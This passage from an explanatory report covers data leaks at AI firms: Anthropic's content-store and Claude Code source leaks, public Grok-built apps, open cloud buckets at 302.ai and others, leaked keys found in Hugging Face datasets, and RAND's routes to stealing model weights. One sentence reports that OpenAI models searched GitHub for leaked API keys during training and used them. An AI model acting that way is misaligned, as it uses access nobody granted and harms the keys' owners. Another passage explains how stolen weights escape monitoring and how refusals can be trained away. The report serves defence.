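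The public default explains the exposure of the pictures and PDFs well, but the exposure of the announcement probably also required a human mistake. If the blogger is right, Sanity would have hidden the announcement as long as it remained a draft, and it became readable because someone published it. That person may have assumed that nothing would appear in public until the website had a page for it.

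Smaller companies have less choice. Sanity's *Datasets* lists private datasets as a paid feature and warns that they revert to public when a trial ends. Fernwood could therefore make its documents private during a trial and find them public again afterward. Sanity also suggests putting a dot in the identifiers of private documents, which is possible on any plan but again depends on someone remembering to do it.

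Ng (2026), in *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*, attributes the leak to human oversight and later to default settings. These explanations are compatible, since the files would have stayed private if either Anthropic or Sanity had chosen differently. They suggest different remedies, though, because Anthropic could correct its own dataset, but only Sanity could protect future customers who don't check their settings.

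### Claude Code's source code

Five days after Fortune's report, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding agent. The company had released version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. The package included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code users run to the readable code programmers write. Outsiders used it to obtain about 1,900 files with some 500,000 lines of code, and copies were all over GitHub within hours. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not include Claude's model weights. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved.

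A publicly readable bucket probably held the code as well. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the source map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) identifies this as a bucket in R2, Cloudflare's storage service. But this detail may rest on one person's account, because SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* attributes it to Chaofan Shou, the researcher who found the leak, and Anthropic's statements to the press don't mention a bucket. R2 buckets are private by default, according to the security company Penligent, so if the reports are right, somebody must have made this one public.

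Closing the bucket wouldn't have kept the code secret. Trend Micro reports that the source map contained the complete original code, so anyone who downloaded the npm package already had it. The leak was mainly a packaging mistake, and the open bucket at most gave people a more convenient copy.

Anthropic again blamed human error. Paz told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but the company denied this. If so, the safeguards failed to catch a 59.8-megabyte file that didn't belong in the package. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a more useful explanation. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* quotes him as saying that "it's never an individual's fault" and that the cause lies in the process, the culture or the infrastructure. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a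 similar way in February 2025, which supports his view. After that leak, the company had good reason to add an automatic check.

A default may have contributed here too. InfoQ reports that Bun, the software Anthropic used to build the program, creates source maps unless the developer turns them off. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked* (2026) quotes Bun's creator as denying that a known bug in Bun was responsible, but that doesn't rule out the default setting, which isn't a bug. InfoQ suggests that developers list either the files to leave out of a package or the ones to include. Like a private default, the second method is safer because an unexpected file stays out until somebody adds it.

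### Grok apps that anyone could open

In November 2026, researchers found a similar default in Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Grok's Build mode turns a written request into a web app and can publish it from the same chat. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) lists the three options for who can open a published app: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". The security company Claroc found the first option already selected in the paid account it tested.

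*Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how Claroc found the apps' addresses in DNS records, which also reveal bucket names. Of 37,571 apps still online, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login. Most were harmless games, calculators and landing pages, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data. The exposed data included a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees and 18 plain-text passwords in a timesheet app's code. This data was inside published apps, and the reports don't cover how Grok stored it.

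The 94.7% figure doesn't measure the default's effect, because many people who make a game want others to play it and would have chosen the public option themselves. The search method may also have inflated the figure, since an app that only its creator opens causes few DNS lookups and is less likely to appear in the records. A fairer test would compare apps containing private data under different default settings.

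SpaceXSI's own staff offer a rough hint of what such a test might find. The company says that employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected, yet staff at SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of the open apps, including one with a confidential plan for training a new salesperson. Some may have used personal accounts, or published before the company introduced that setting. Anyone else must have deliberately opened their app despite the private default. It is impossible to say how many exposures the setting prevented without knowing how many staff apps stayed private. SpaceXSI took down all 24 apps, but as of 12 November Popular AI had found no report that it had changed the default for other users.

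## 302.ai and other AI services that left datasets and user files open

An open storage container at 302.ai exposed customers' private files, whereas Anthropic's leaked drafts were the company's own material. 302.ai sells access to other companies' AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It passes each customer's request to the chosen model and returns the answer. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million of 302.ai's files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, in a public container on Microsoft Azure.

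### What 302.ai had stored

According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), images took up nearly 9 terabytes, videos 7.7 and audio files 5.6, together about 98% of the total.

The text took up much less space but was probably more revealing. More than 144,000 files, under 1% of all files, were chat logs. They recorded users' questions, the assistant's replies, the model used, the time and the cost. Some included dates of birth, genders, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. At least 26,000 ZIP archives held conversation summaries, prompts, answers and attached files. There were also documents about language-model research, and others that someone seemed to have uploaded for private analysis.

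Businesses also used 302.ai, so some of the people in the logs may never have heard of it. Cybernews found logs from the customer-support chatbot of a prominent sex doll manufacturer, which it didn't name. The manufacturer's customers would have had no reason to think that another company was keeping their conversations.

The files were in 302.ai's own storage, so the companies that make the models did not necessarily suffer a breach. An intermediary can create an extra copy of each conversation, and deleting a chat or changing a privacy setting with the model's maker does not affect that copy. To bill customers, 302.ai needed to record the cost of each request but not the full text. It may have kept the text so that customers could return to old conversations.

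The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report about MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. HD Moore of the security company Dragos said MiniMax's cloud infrastructure had exposed confidential data, including data from users who had opted out of storage, and that unidentified outsiders had accessed it. "Cloud infrastructure" could mean a bucket, a database or something else.

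### How the container was open

Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident but couldn't be certain how the files had become public. Its researchers counted 17.6 million files, which they could hardly have done without a way to list them. Of Azure's two levels of anonymous access, only the broader one, "Container", allows listing, so somebody at 302.ai, or software acting for the company, had probably chosen that level.

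302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. It is unknown how long the container had been open. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded the files. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can look for stolen files on sale but can't see who has requested files from 302.ai's storage. 302.ai could have checked its access logs if it had turned on detailed logging.

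Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief would need about two days to copy the whole collection but only about an hour to copy everything except the images, videos and audio, so the collection's size wouldn't have protected the chats.

### Four other open buckets

Cybernews also found open buckets belonging to WotNot, an Indian company that makes software for building chatbots, and to the Android app Video AI Art Generator & Maker. Jeremiah Fowler, an independent researcher, found two more, belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator, and ClarityCheck, which searches for people by photograph, name or phone number. Of the five services, ClarityCheck is the least clearly an AI company.

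| Service | Storage | Contents | Size | Found by | Time open | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai | Azure | Chat logs, media, documents | 17.6 million files, 22.72 TB | Cybernews | Not known | Took the files offline |
| GenNomis | Amazon S3 | Explicit AI images, prompts, photos of real people | 93,485 files, 47.8 GB | Fowler | At least two days in March 2025 | Closed the bucket without replying |
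| WotNot | Google Cloud | Passports, medical records, CVs | 346,381 files | Cybernews | At least ten weeks in 2024 | Closed the bucket after repeated warnings |
| Video AI Art Generator & Maker | Google Cloud | Users' photos and videos, other media | 8.27 million files | Cybernews | Not known | Closed the bucket after a warning |
| ClarityCheck | Amazon S3 | Faces, profile pictures, screenshots | Over 9 million files, about 450 GB | Fowler, from the website's code | Not known | Disputed that the files were public |

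GenNomis could swap faces in pictures and make explicit images of people. In *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach*, Fowler (2025) describes files that linked users' prompts to the resulting pictures. He also saw ordinary photographs of real people, which users had probably uploaded for face swaps, and what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children.

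Fowler attributed the bucket to GenNomis and its parent company, AI-NOMIS, from its name and contents, but couldn't tell whether they or a contractor managed it. According to The Register's *GenAI website goes dark after explicit fakes exposed* (2025), he found it on 10 March and reported it two days later. "They took it down immediately with no reply," he told the publication. A folder called Face Swap had disappeared before he sent the warning. He doesn't know why, but the disappearance suggests that somebody was still managing the files while strangers could read them. Both companies' websites went offline several days later.

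WotNot was much slower to act. According to Electronics Media's *WotNot exposes 346K sensitive customer files*, Cybernews discovered the bucket on 27 August 2024 and sent its first warning on 9 September. Getting the bucket closed then took a dozen follow-up emails and more than two months. When Cybernews published its findings, WotNot still hadn't answered its questions.

Strangers could have found the bucket during that delay. In Izhikevich and colleagues' pilot, the first download from a decoy bucket came within a month. WotNot's bucket stayed open for at least 74 days after Cybernews found it, and nobody has said how long it had been open before that. WotNot was far less famous than the organisations named on the decoys, so strangers may have taken longer to find its bucket. But SC Media lists Merck and the University of California among the users of its chatbot builder, and the passports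 in the bucket would be valuable to a thief even if the company was little known.

Users' own uploads made up a little under a quarter of the files in the Android app's bucket. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor exposes nearly two million user images and videos* reports more than 1.5 million images and 385,000 videos from users. Many of the other files were presumably pictures and videos that the app had generated.

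ClarityCheck's website told users that their image searches were "private and secure". But Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reports that anyone could open the files through an address in the site's publicly available code. The company argued that the files weren't publicly exposed because a visitor needed an address that search engines hadn't indexed, according to Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*.

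This is a weak defence because the website sent out the address in its code and the bucket didn't require a login. The company may have thought of the address as a kind of password, but unlike a signed link, it had no signature or expiry date.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all keep new storage private by default, so a person or some software probably granted public access to these five buckets. In an app that shows people their own pictures, a developer may open the bucket because that is the easiest way to make the pictures load.

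The evidence for these cases comes mainly from the people who found them. Once the owner closes a bucket, nobody else can check the count, although The Register saw a screenshot of folder names from GenNomis. Cybernews and Fowler looked at some of the contents, so their descriptions are better evidence that the files were private than those of Cable and colleagues, who judged most files by their names alone. However, getting that evidence meant looking at strangers' documents and pictures. Fowler says he limits this by taking a few screenshots and not downloading the data.

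### Buckets and databases

Journalists and researchers often call an open bucket a "database". *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) does this for 302.ai. Fowler also calls GenNomis's storage a database, though The Register identifies it as an S3 bucket. Coverage of ClarityCheck and the Android app uses "bucket" and "database" for the same storage.

A bucket stores whole files and returns each one by name, while a database stores records and can search inside them, for example to find every message sent by one user. Outsiders can often find a database server by trying internet addresses. They may also find an open database easier to use than a bucket, because they can retrieve the most valuable records without copying the rest.

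An owner who checks only storage buckets can miss an exposed database. Suppose Fernwood, the invented start-up, keeps customers' recordings in a bucket and the transcripts in a database that anyone can search. S3Scanner could correctly report that strangers can't list the bucket, but the transcripts would still be exposed. Turning on Block Public Access wouldn't protect them, since it applies only to S3.

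Several well-known AI exposures involved databases. In 2025, Cybernews found an open server belonging to Vyro AI, whose image app ImagineArt has more than 10 million downloads. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) explains that the server ran Elasticsearch, a program for quickly storing and searching large amounts of data.

Veritone, an American AI company with government customers, also left two Elasticsearch servers open. The security company UpGuard found them in March 2024, and Biometric Update says they contained 464 million and 1.2 billion documents. Veritone secured them within about a week.

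Commentators disagreed about who was to blame, as they did over Anthropic's content store. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) reported that Elasticsearch didn't require a login by default. That was true only of versions before 8.0, which came out in February 2022, so Veritone was presumably running an older version or had turned the protection off. Biometric Update holds Veritone responsible because Elasticsearch can require a login and its makers had openly said that users needed to set this up. But customers can miss or ignore a warning in the documentation.

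Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to various language models, kept its data in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. The news site 404 Media reports that Firebase's defaults made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user and access an app's stored data. The mistake resembles opening an S3 bucket to the Authenticated Users group, which includes anyone with an AWS account.

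A researcher who goes by Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI because of a Firebase misconfiguration. He reported the problem on 20 January 2026 to Codeway, the app's developer, which fixed it within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iPhone and iPad apps he tested. If the flaw is that common, the platform's design is probably part of the cause, but Harry may have picked apps that were more likely than average to have it.

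Some reports don't establish what kind of store was open. *Eyecare & Healthtech Company Exposed Almost 5 Million Medical Records* (Fowler, 2024) describes a "non-password-protected database" belonging to Care1, which makes AI software for optometrists. *Online AI Mental Health and Addiction Treatment Provider Exposed Patient Data* (Fowler, 2024) uses the same phrase for records from Confidant Health. Fowler also used it for GenNomis's bucket, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the Care1 and Confidant Health stores were buckets or databases.

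### Whether the files were training data

None of the reports on the five buckets shows that a company had trained a model on the files or planned to. GenNomis's prompts and pictures would be convenient training data for an image generator, which learns from images paired with text. But a service might also keep them to show users their past work, and an outsider usually can't tell from a file why it was kept.

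News coverage can also blur the distinction between training data and trained models. Fortune (2023) wrote that Microsoft's researchers exposed 38 terabytes while uploading training data, but the researchers' download instructions were for models they had already trained.

The evidence of exposed training material is clearer outside buckets. The documents on Veritone's servers included AI training data, employees' login details and data from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, some of them at large technology companies. These tools could give strangers access to training datasets, the raw data behind them and the models themselves.

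Labelling can also expose people. Flock, which makes AI-powered cameras that read number plates, accidentally exposed its instructions for labellers and a web panel that tracked their work. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that workers in the Philippines were classifying footage that included people and vehicles in the United States. The people filmed hadn't uploaded anything, and most had probably never considered that a stranger might label pictures of them.

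If a company trains on private files, an exposure is harder to undo. The team may have made working copies for labellers and for the machines that run the training, and closing one bucket doesn't remove those copies. The trained model may also have memorised some of the text or pictures, so deleting the original files doesn't necessarily remove that material from the model.

### Harm to the people in the files

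Published reports on the five buckets describe a risk of harm, but no known fraud or blackmail. The severity of that risk depends more on what the files contain than on how many there are. WotNot's bucket had far fewer files than 302.ai's, but Bitdefender's *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (2024) lists identity documents, CVs and travel itineraries among them. SC Media quotes Cybernews's researchers as calling such documents "a complete toolkit for identity theft". A thief with somebody's passport scan, address and employment history could apply for credit in that person's name. Medical records, unlike passports, can't be replaced once they leak.

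Faces are just as permanent. Malwarebytes warns that criminals can use a picture for impersonation or targeted scams once they connect it to a name, an email address or a phone number. ClarityCheck had a second misconfiguration that exposed email addresses and phone numbers, and the two leaks together would be much worse than either alone if a stranger could match those details to the photographs.

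Fowler couldn't tell whether the people in the photographs uploaded to GenNomis had agreed to their use. If they hadn't, whoever made explicit images of them had wronged them before anyone opened the bucket, and the exposure gave strangers a chance to spread the images or use them for extortion. Malwarebytes' *“Nudify” deepfakes stored unprotected online* adds that someone can make such fakes from public pictures, so people who never used the service can also be at risk.

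Private chats are revealing in a different way, because people tell chatbots things they might not put in any official record. Chat & Ask AI's database held users' complete histories, including the times of their messages and the names they had given their chatbots. Months of questions about an illness can reveal much more than a single question, such as how the illness affected someone's work and marriage. Removing names doesn't anonymize such logs if the user has typed in a date of birth and a home address, as some of 302.ai's users had. A criminal could also quote a real support conversation to make a fake email from the company convincing.

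The people affected may be hard to warn, even where data-protection law requires it. 302.ai might know which business paid for a chatbot but not who had talked to it. The business would then have to work out which of its customers were in the logs, which it could do only if 302.ai told it which conversations had been in the container.

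## Leaked keys that open private buckets and models

A private bucket can still leak if somebody publishes a key to it, and public training data contains many such keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes Truffle Security's search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and training data. The company scanned 187 million files, totaling 7.6 petabytes, and found 221,303 different secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that still worked.

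The secrets were in 6,003 datasets, fewer than 1% of those on the site. The true numbers are probably higher, because the scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 of some 815,000 datasets.

### How a secret scanner works

Truffle Security used TruffleHog, its open-source scanner, which searches text for strings that match the formats of known kinds of secret. A long-lived Amazon access key, for example, has a 20-character identifier that begins with AKIA and a 40-character secret string. A scanner looking for these keys can skip any text that doesn't contain AKIA. According to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, TruffleHog recognises more than 800 kinds of secret.

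A string in the right format may be an example from a tutorial or a key its owner cancelled years ago, so TruffleHog tries to log in with it. For an Amazon key, it signs a request to AWS's Security Token Service, which returns the account number and identity the key belongs to, or an error if the key doesn't work. The request succeeds with any working key, even one with no other permissions, and the reply contains none of the customer's files.

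This check removes nearly all false alarms but also excludes some real secrets. A database password may work only from inside the owner's network, and a private key for logging in to a server usually doesn't show which server it opens.

Logging in with a stranger's key is more intrusive than listing an open bucket, because the owner has clearly tried to keep strangers out. Truffle Security went beyond checking logins and measured the size of some databases and buckets. Ayrey says the company read no database records, listed no file names and downloaded no files.

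### What the keys could open

The table shows the secrets that matter most for stored data, models and software.

| Kind of secret | Number working | What the holders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | Log in to hosted databases |
| Google service-account keys | 8,557 | Log in to 3,811 cloud projects |
| Amazon access keys | 3,343 | Log in to AWS; 907 could list buckets |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | Log in to Hugging Face; 237 had write access |
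| GitHub tokens | 349 | Log in to GitHub; 223 could change code |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Upload packaged programs for others to run |

These six kinds make up only about a tenth of the total, so the headline figure is a poor measure of how many keys open a bucket.

The 907 Amazon keys revealed 8,676 buckets, which held at least 185 terabytes in S3's standard storage class. This figure excludes files in S3's cheaper archive classes. One account held 66.9 terabytes, more than a third of the total. Many bucket names contained words such as "backup", "customer" and "billing".

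For the largest accounts, Truffle Security also checked each bucket's policy and Block Public Access settings. Buckets that blocked public access held 51.7 terabytes. The other 133 terabytes may not all have been public, because the company didn't check the smaller accounts.

Truffle Security used the keys to measure 185 terabytes of data, but deliberately didn't test whether they could open any of the files. AWS has separate permissions for seeing a bucket's size and opening its files, and some of the keys may have belonged to monitoring programs that can't read files at all. But some of the 2,436 keys that couldn't list buckets may still open one if the holder knows its name, and a script that contains a key often contains the bucket's name too.

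Ayrey writes that one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on roughly 3.7% of the world's population, which would be about 300 million people. This is his most alarming claim, but it is harder to assess because he has not yet explained how the company estimated the number of people without reading the data. He has promised a separate article on this.

### Why closing the bucket doesn't help

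Suppose Fernwood, the invented start-up, has closed the fernwood-speech bucket by deleting the careless policy and turning on all four Block Public Access settings. One of its engineers then posts a script online to ask why it is slow. The script copies recordings out of the bucket and contains her access key.

A stranger who copies the key can use it to sign a request for backup.sql, even though the bucket is private. S3 checks that the signature is valid and that the engineer has permission to read the file, then returns it. Block Public Access doesn't prevent this, because it only blocks access granted to the public, and the request uses permission granted to the engineer.

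The harm depends on what the engineer's key allows. If Fernwood had given the script a key that could read only clips.zip, the stranger would have got the recordings but not the customer database. Many teams instead use one key with access to everything so they don't have to work out which permissions each new script needs. AWS can also issue keys that expire within hours, and one of those would probably have stopped working long before anyone found it in a dataset.

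### One key pasted into a chatbot

Most of the secrets had leaked somewhere else before they reached Hugging Face. In *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets*, Marshall found more than 17,000 working secrets in public code on GitLab. TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset* describes an earlier scan in which Truffle Security found nearly 12,000 in part of Common Crawl, the web archive. People who build training datasets copy this material in bulk, including the secrets.

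Chat logs are a newer source of leaked keys. Someone pasted Python code for using AWS into a chatbot, including a working key that belonged to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with language models. Others republished all or part of the collection, and Truffle Security found about 18 copies of the key.

Somebody pasted another key, for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a conversation with ChatGPT. That key spread much further, to 1,131 datasets, through WildChat, another collection of chats. Overall, 44% of the working secrets were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in at least ten. The Stack, a large collection of public code, and its copies contained 51,571 different working secrets, almost a quarter of the total.

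Deleting the original post or dataset therefore achieves little. The owner needs to revoke the key only once, at the service that issued it, to stop every copy from working. Ayrey writes that even revoking the Infura key "at the source" would do nothing about the other 1,130 copies, which is misleading. The copies would remain, but they would be harmless, as he says later in the same article.

The owner of a leaked key has to know about the leak to revoke the key. Hugging Face has built TruffleHog into its site and emails anyone who uploads a file containing a working secret. Ayrey blames the remaining secrets partly on people who ignore these emails. But every working cloud key that he could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher, so the emails about those keys go to people who can't revoke them.

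Even an owner who knows a key has leaked may put off revoking it, because doing so breaks every program that uses it. The usual procedure is to create a second key, move each program to it, then disable the first key and see what stops working before deleting it. This can take days if nobody has kept a list of the programs, and the leaked key works in the meantime. A company that suspects someone has already found the key should disable it first and repair the programs afterwards.

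Software also looks for leaked keys. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the models found such keys and used them. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

### What a thief can do with model weights

A leaked key can expose model weights as easily as customer records, but the harm is different. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, studied how to protect the weights of the most advanced models. It focused on weights because they combine the results of the data, the computing power and the developers' improvements to the training method that make such a model expensive. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

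Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs computers to run the model, but RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but might be able to infer it from the weights file.

A thief who runs the model on private hardware escapes the owner's usage limits, monitoring and bans, along with any filters the owner runs alongside the model. The model still refuses some requests because it learned to in training, but further training on examples of compliance can largely remove those refusals at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The thief can also adapt the model for a competing product, or search it for weaknesses and then try them on the version the owner sells.

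This is much more than a stranger gets from an unprotected server that runs a model. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to a model or related software, and that only 2% required a login. The owner of such a server can shut strangers out at any time, but can't take back a weights file that someone has copied.

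Stolen training data mainly harms the people described in it, as with the passports and chats in the last section. Someone would still have to pay to train a model on it. RAND also points out that developers often collect their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so others may have it too.

For a small company, leaked training data can do more harm than leaked weights. If Fernwood made its model by training a free speech-recognition model on customers' recordings, a competitor could start from the same free model. Losing the weights would therefore be a nuisance, but losing the recordings would be far worse.

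### Keys that open private models

A company that keeps private models on Hugging Face doesn't manage a bucket itself. Its programs log in with a token, and anyone else who has the token can download the same models.

Of the working Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 came from other people's material and 63 were in datasets that the token's owner had published. One belonged to the head of product at an AI infrastructure start-up, who had left it in the company's own test data. Hugging Face automatically revokes tokens that leak into public repositories, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. A thief can also use a token with write access to replace a model with a sabotaged one. The link from Microsoft's researchers made the same attack possible.

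For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz looked for leaks from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading privately owned AI companies that leaves out giants such as Google and Microsoft. Wiz found working secrets from 65% of the listed companies that had a presence on GitHub, as all but a few did. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

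Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners often miss, including old versions of files, employees' personal repositories and deleted forks. A fork is a copy of a repository, and its contents can remain available on GitHub after its owner deletes it. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories of its own and only 14 employees with GitHub accounts. Wiz also added search patterns for newer AI services, because a scanner can't detect a key format it has no pattern for.

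In one deleted fork, Wiz's researchers found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, which exposed the training data for many private models. The company didn't let Wiz name it, so outsiders can't judge how valuable the models were. Nobody has said whether a stranger used the token before Wiz found it. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the 50 companies never arrived or got no reply, so some of the other keys may have kept working for a long time.

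A flaw at the hosting service can expose private models even if no customer leaks a token. The Information describes an experiment in which Wiz uploaded a language model containing malicious code to Hugging Face. The code ran on Hugging Face's servers, where Wiz's researchers could read and edit other customers' private models.

### The theft at Fireworks AI

In 2026, intruders reached private weights at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company said in its first statement that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets.

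Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in a second breach, the intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines and used it to reach those machines on 24 October. In an updated notice on 9 November, Fireworks gave a much longer list of what the intruders had accessed. 林 reports that the list included some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

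The known harm so far comes from stolen data. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* summarises notices in which Uber said that hackers used the stolen credentials to enter its account with the provider. At least 7,870 people in three states were affected. Fireworks suspects a criminal group that steals access to AI models to use or resell, so the intruders may have wanted computing power and taken the data because it was there.

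It is unknown whether the weights were in a bucket, or how much of each model the intruders got. Part of a weights file normally won't run by itself. But many of Fireworks' customers use open models, and a thief who got part of an adapted version of one might be able to fill in the missing parts from the public original.

### Whether a leading model has leaked from an open bucket

No major lab's unreleased weights are known to have leaked through an open bucket or through a container registry, which stores packaged programs that sometimes include a model.

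RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already shared the file outside the company. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and it soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

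Both leaks became known because somebody posted the weights publicly. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a theft if the thief kept the copy for private use. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

That is a strong reason to doubt the public record on theft in general, but a weaker reason to doubt it on open buckets. Security companies constantly search for open buckets and like to publish what they find, and a famous lab's unreleased model would attract more attention than almost anything else they could find. If one had been in a bucket with an obvious name whose contents anyone could list, the exposure would probably have become public. But a checkpoint called run7-step90000 in a randomly named bucket could easily have escaped notice, since surveys of open buckets mostly look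 for database dumps, backups and passwords. A lab that found and closed such a bucket itself would have little reason to announce it.

The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence that leading labs don't often leave their best models publicly readable. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has copied weights with a leaked key, because the download would look like ordinary use and only someone with the owner's logs could detect it.

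### How RAND ranks the routes to stolen weights

RAND lists 38 methods for stealing model weights and scores each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on how feasible it would be for five kinds of attacker. The attackers range in capability from roughly one person with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion and assume the target is an average technology company with basic security. The table compares the methods closest to open storage with two others.

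| Route | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | Major state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inferring weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

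An open bucket counts as incorrect configuration, which RAND rates below exposed credentials for every kind of attacker and never above 3. This is probably because the scores include the chance that the weakness exists. An attacker with a billion dollars can search very thoroughly for an open bucket, but still depends on the owner having left one open. Configuration errors are among the more promising routes for an amateur, who lacks the skills or access that most other routes require.

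These categories overlap, and an AI team's storage can easily have several of the weaknesses at once. RAND classifies Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak as incorrect configuration, although Microsoft's researchers had also exposed a credential by posting their link on GitHub. RAND's examples of less secure copies include checkpoints left over from training and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. If one of those is in an old bucket and the bucket's key is in a published script, a thief can use the key to take the copy without attacking the well-guarded original.

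In a later report, RAND applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training a model. It lists 44 routes and considers insights harder to protect than weights because insights are spread more widely across an organisation.

RAND advises developers to start by keeping every copy of a model's weights in a small number of monitored systems. At higher levels of security, staff use the model only through software that makes it hard to copy, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. This limit makes large files slow to steal. A thief with a leaked key and a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. If the hardware allowed only ten megabits per second, the same theft would take nine days, giving the owner much more time to notice.

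## Private by default at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face

A private default protects a bucket whose owner never looks at the settings, though it can't stop a thief who has a leaked key. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all keep new storage private, but they differ in how much they do to stop the owner from making it public by mistake later. Hugging Face makes new models and datasets public unless the user or organisation chooses otherwise.

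Amazon's main protection against such mistakes is Block Public Access, which it launched in 2018.

### Amazon's four switches

Block Public Access doesn't delete a bucket's permissions. It makes S3 reject or ignore the ones that would let in the public. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes four switches:

| Switch | What S3 does when it is on |
|---|---|
| BlockPublicAcls | Rejects new public ACLs, including any that arrive with an uploaded file; existing ones still work |
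| IgnorePublicAcls | Ignores all public ACLs, old and new |
| BlockPublicPolicy | Rejects new bucket policies that allow public access; existing ones still work |
| RestrictPublicBuckets | If a bucket has a public policy, admits only AWS services and authorised users from the owner's account |

BlockPublicAcls and BlockPublicPolicy take effect only when somebody tries to change a permission, so they don't close a bucket that is already open. Suppose Fernwood, the invented start-up, finds the policy that exposed its customer database and turns on only these two settings. Nobody can add another public policy, but strangers can still download backup.sql. Fernwood has to turn on RestrictPublicBuckets or delete the policy to stop the downloads.

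IgnorePublicAcls is useful for old programs that attach a public ACL to every file they upload. AWS rejects those uploads when BlockPublicAcls is on. With only IgnorePublicAcls on, the uploads succeed, but the ACLs don't make the files public.

RestrictPublicBuckets can unexpectedly block outside accounts that were given access deliberately. Suppose the policy on fernwood-speech also has a statement giving a labelling contractor's AWS account access to the recordings. The public statement makes S3 treat the whole policy as public, so the contractor loses access too. Deleting the public statement would restore the contractor's access, even with RestrictPublicBuckets still on. But an engineer who doesn't know this might turn the switch off instead, which would reopen the bucket to the public.

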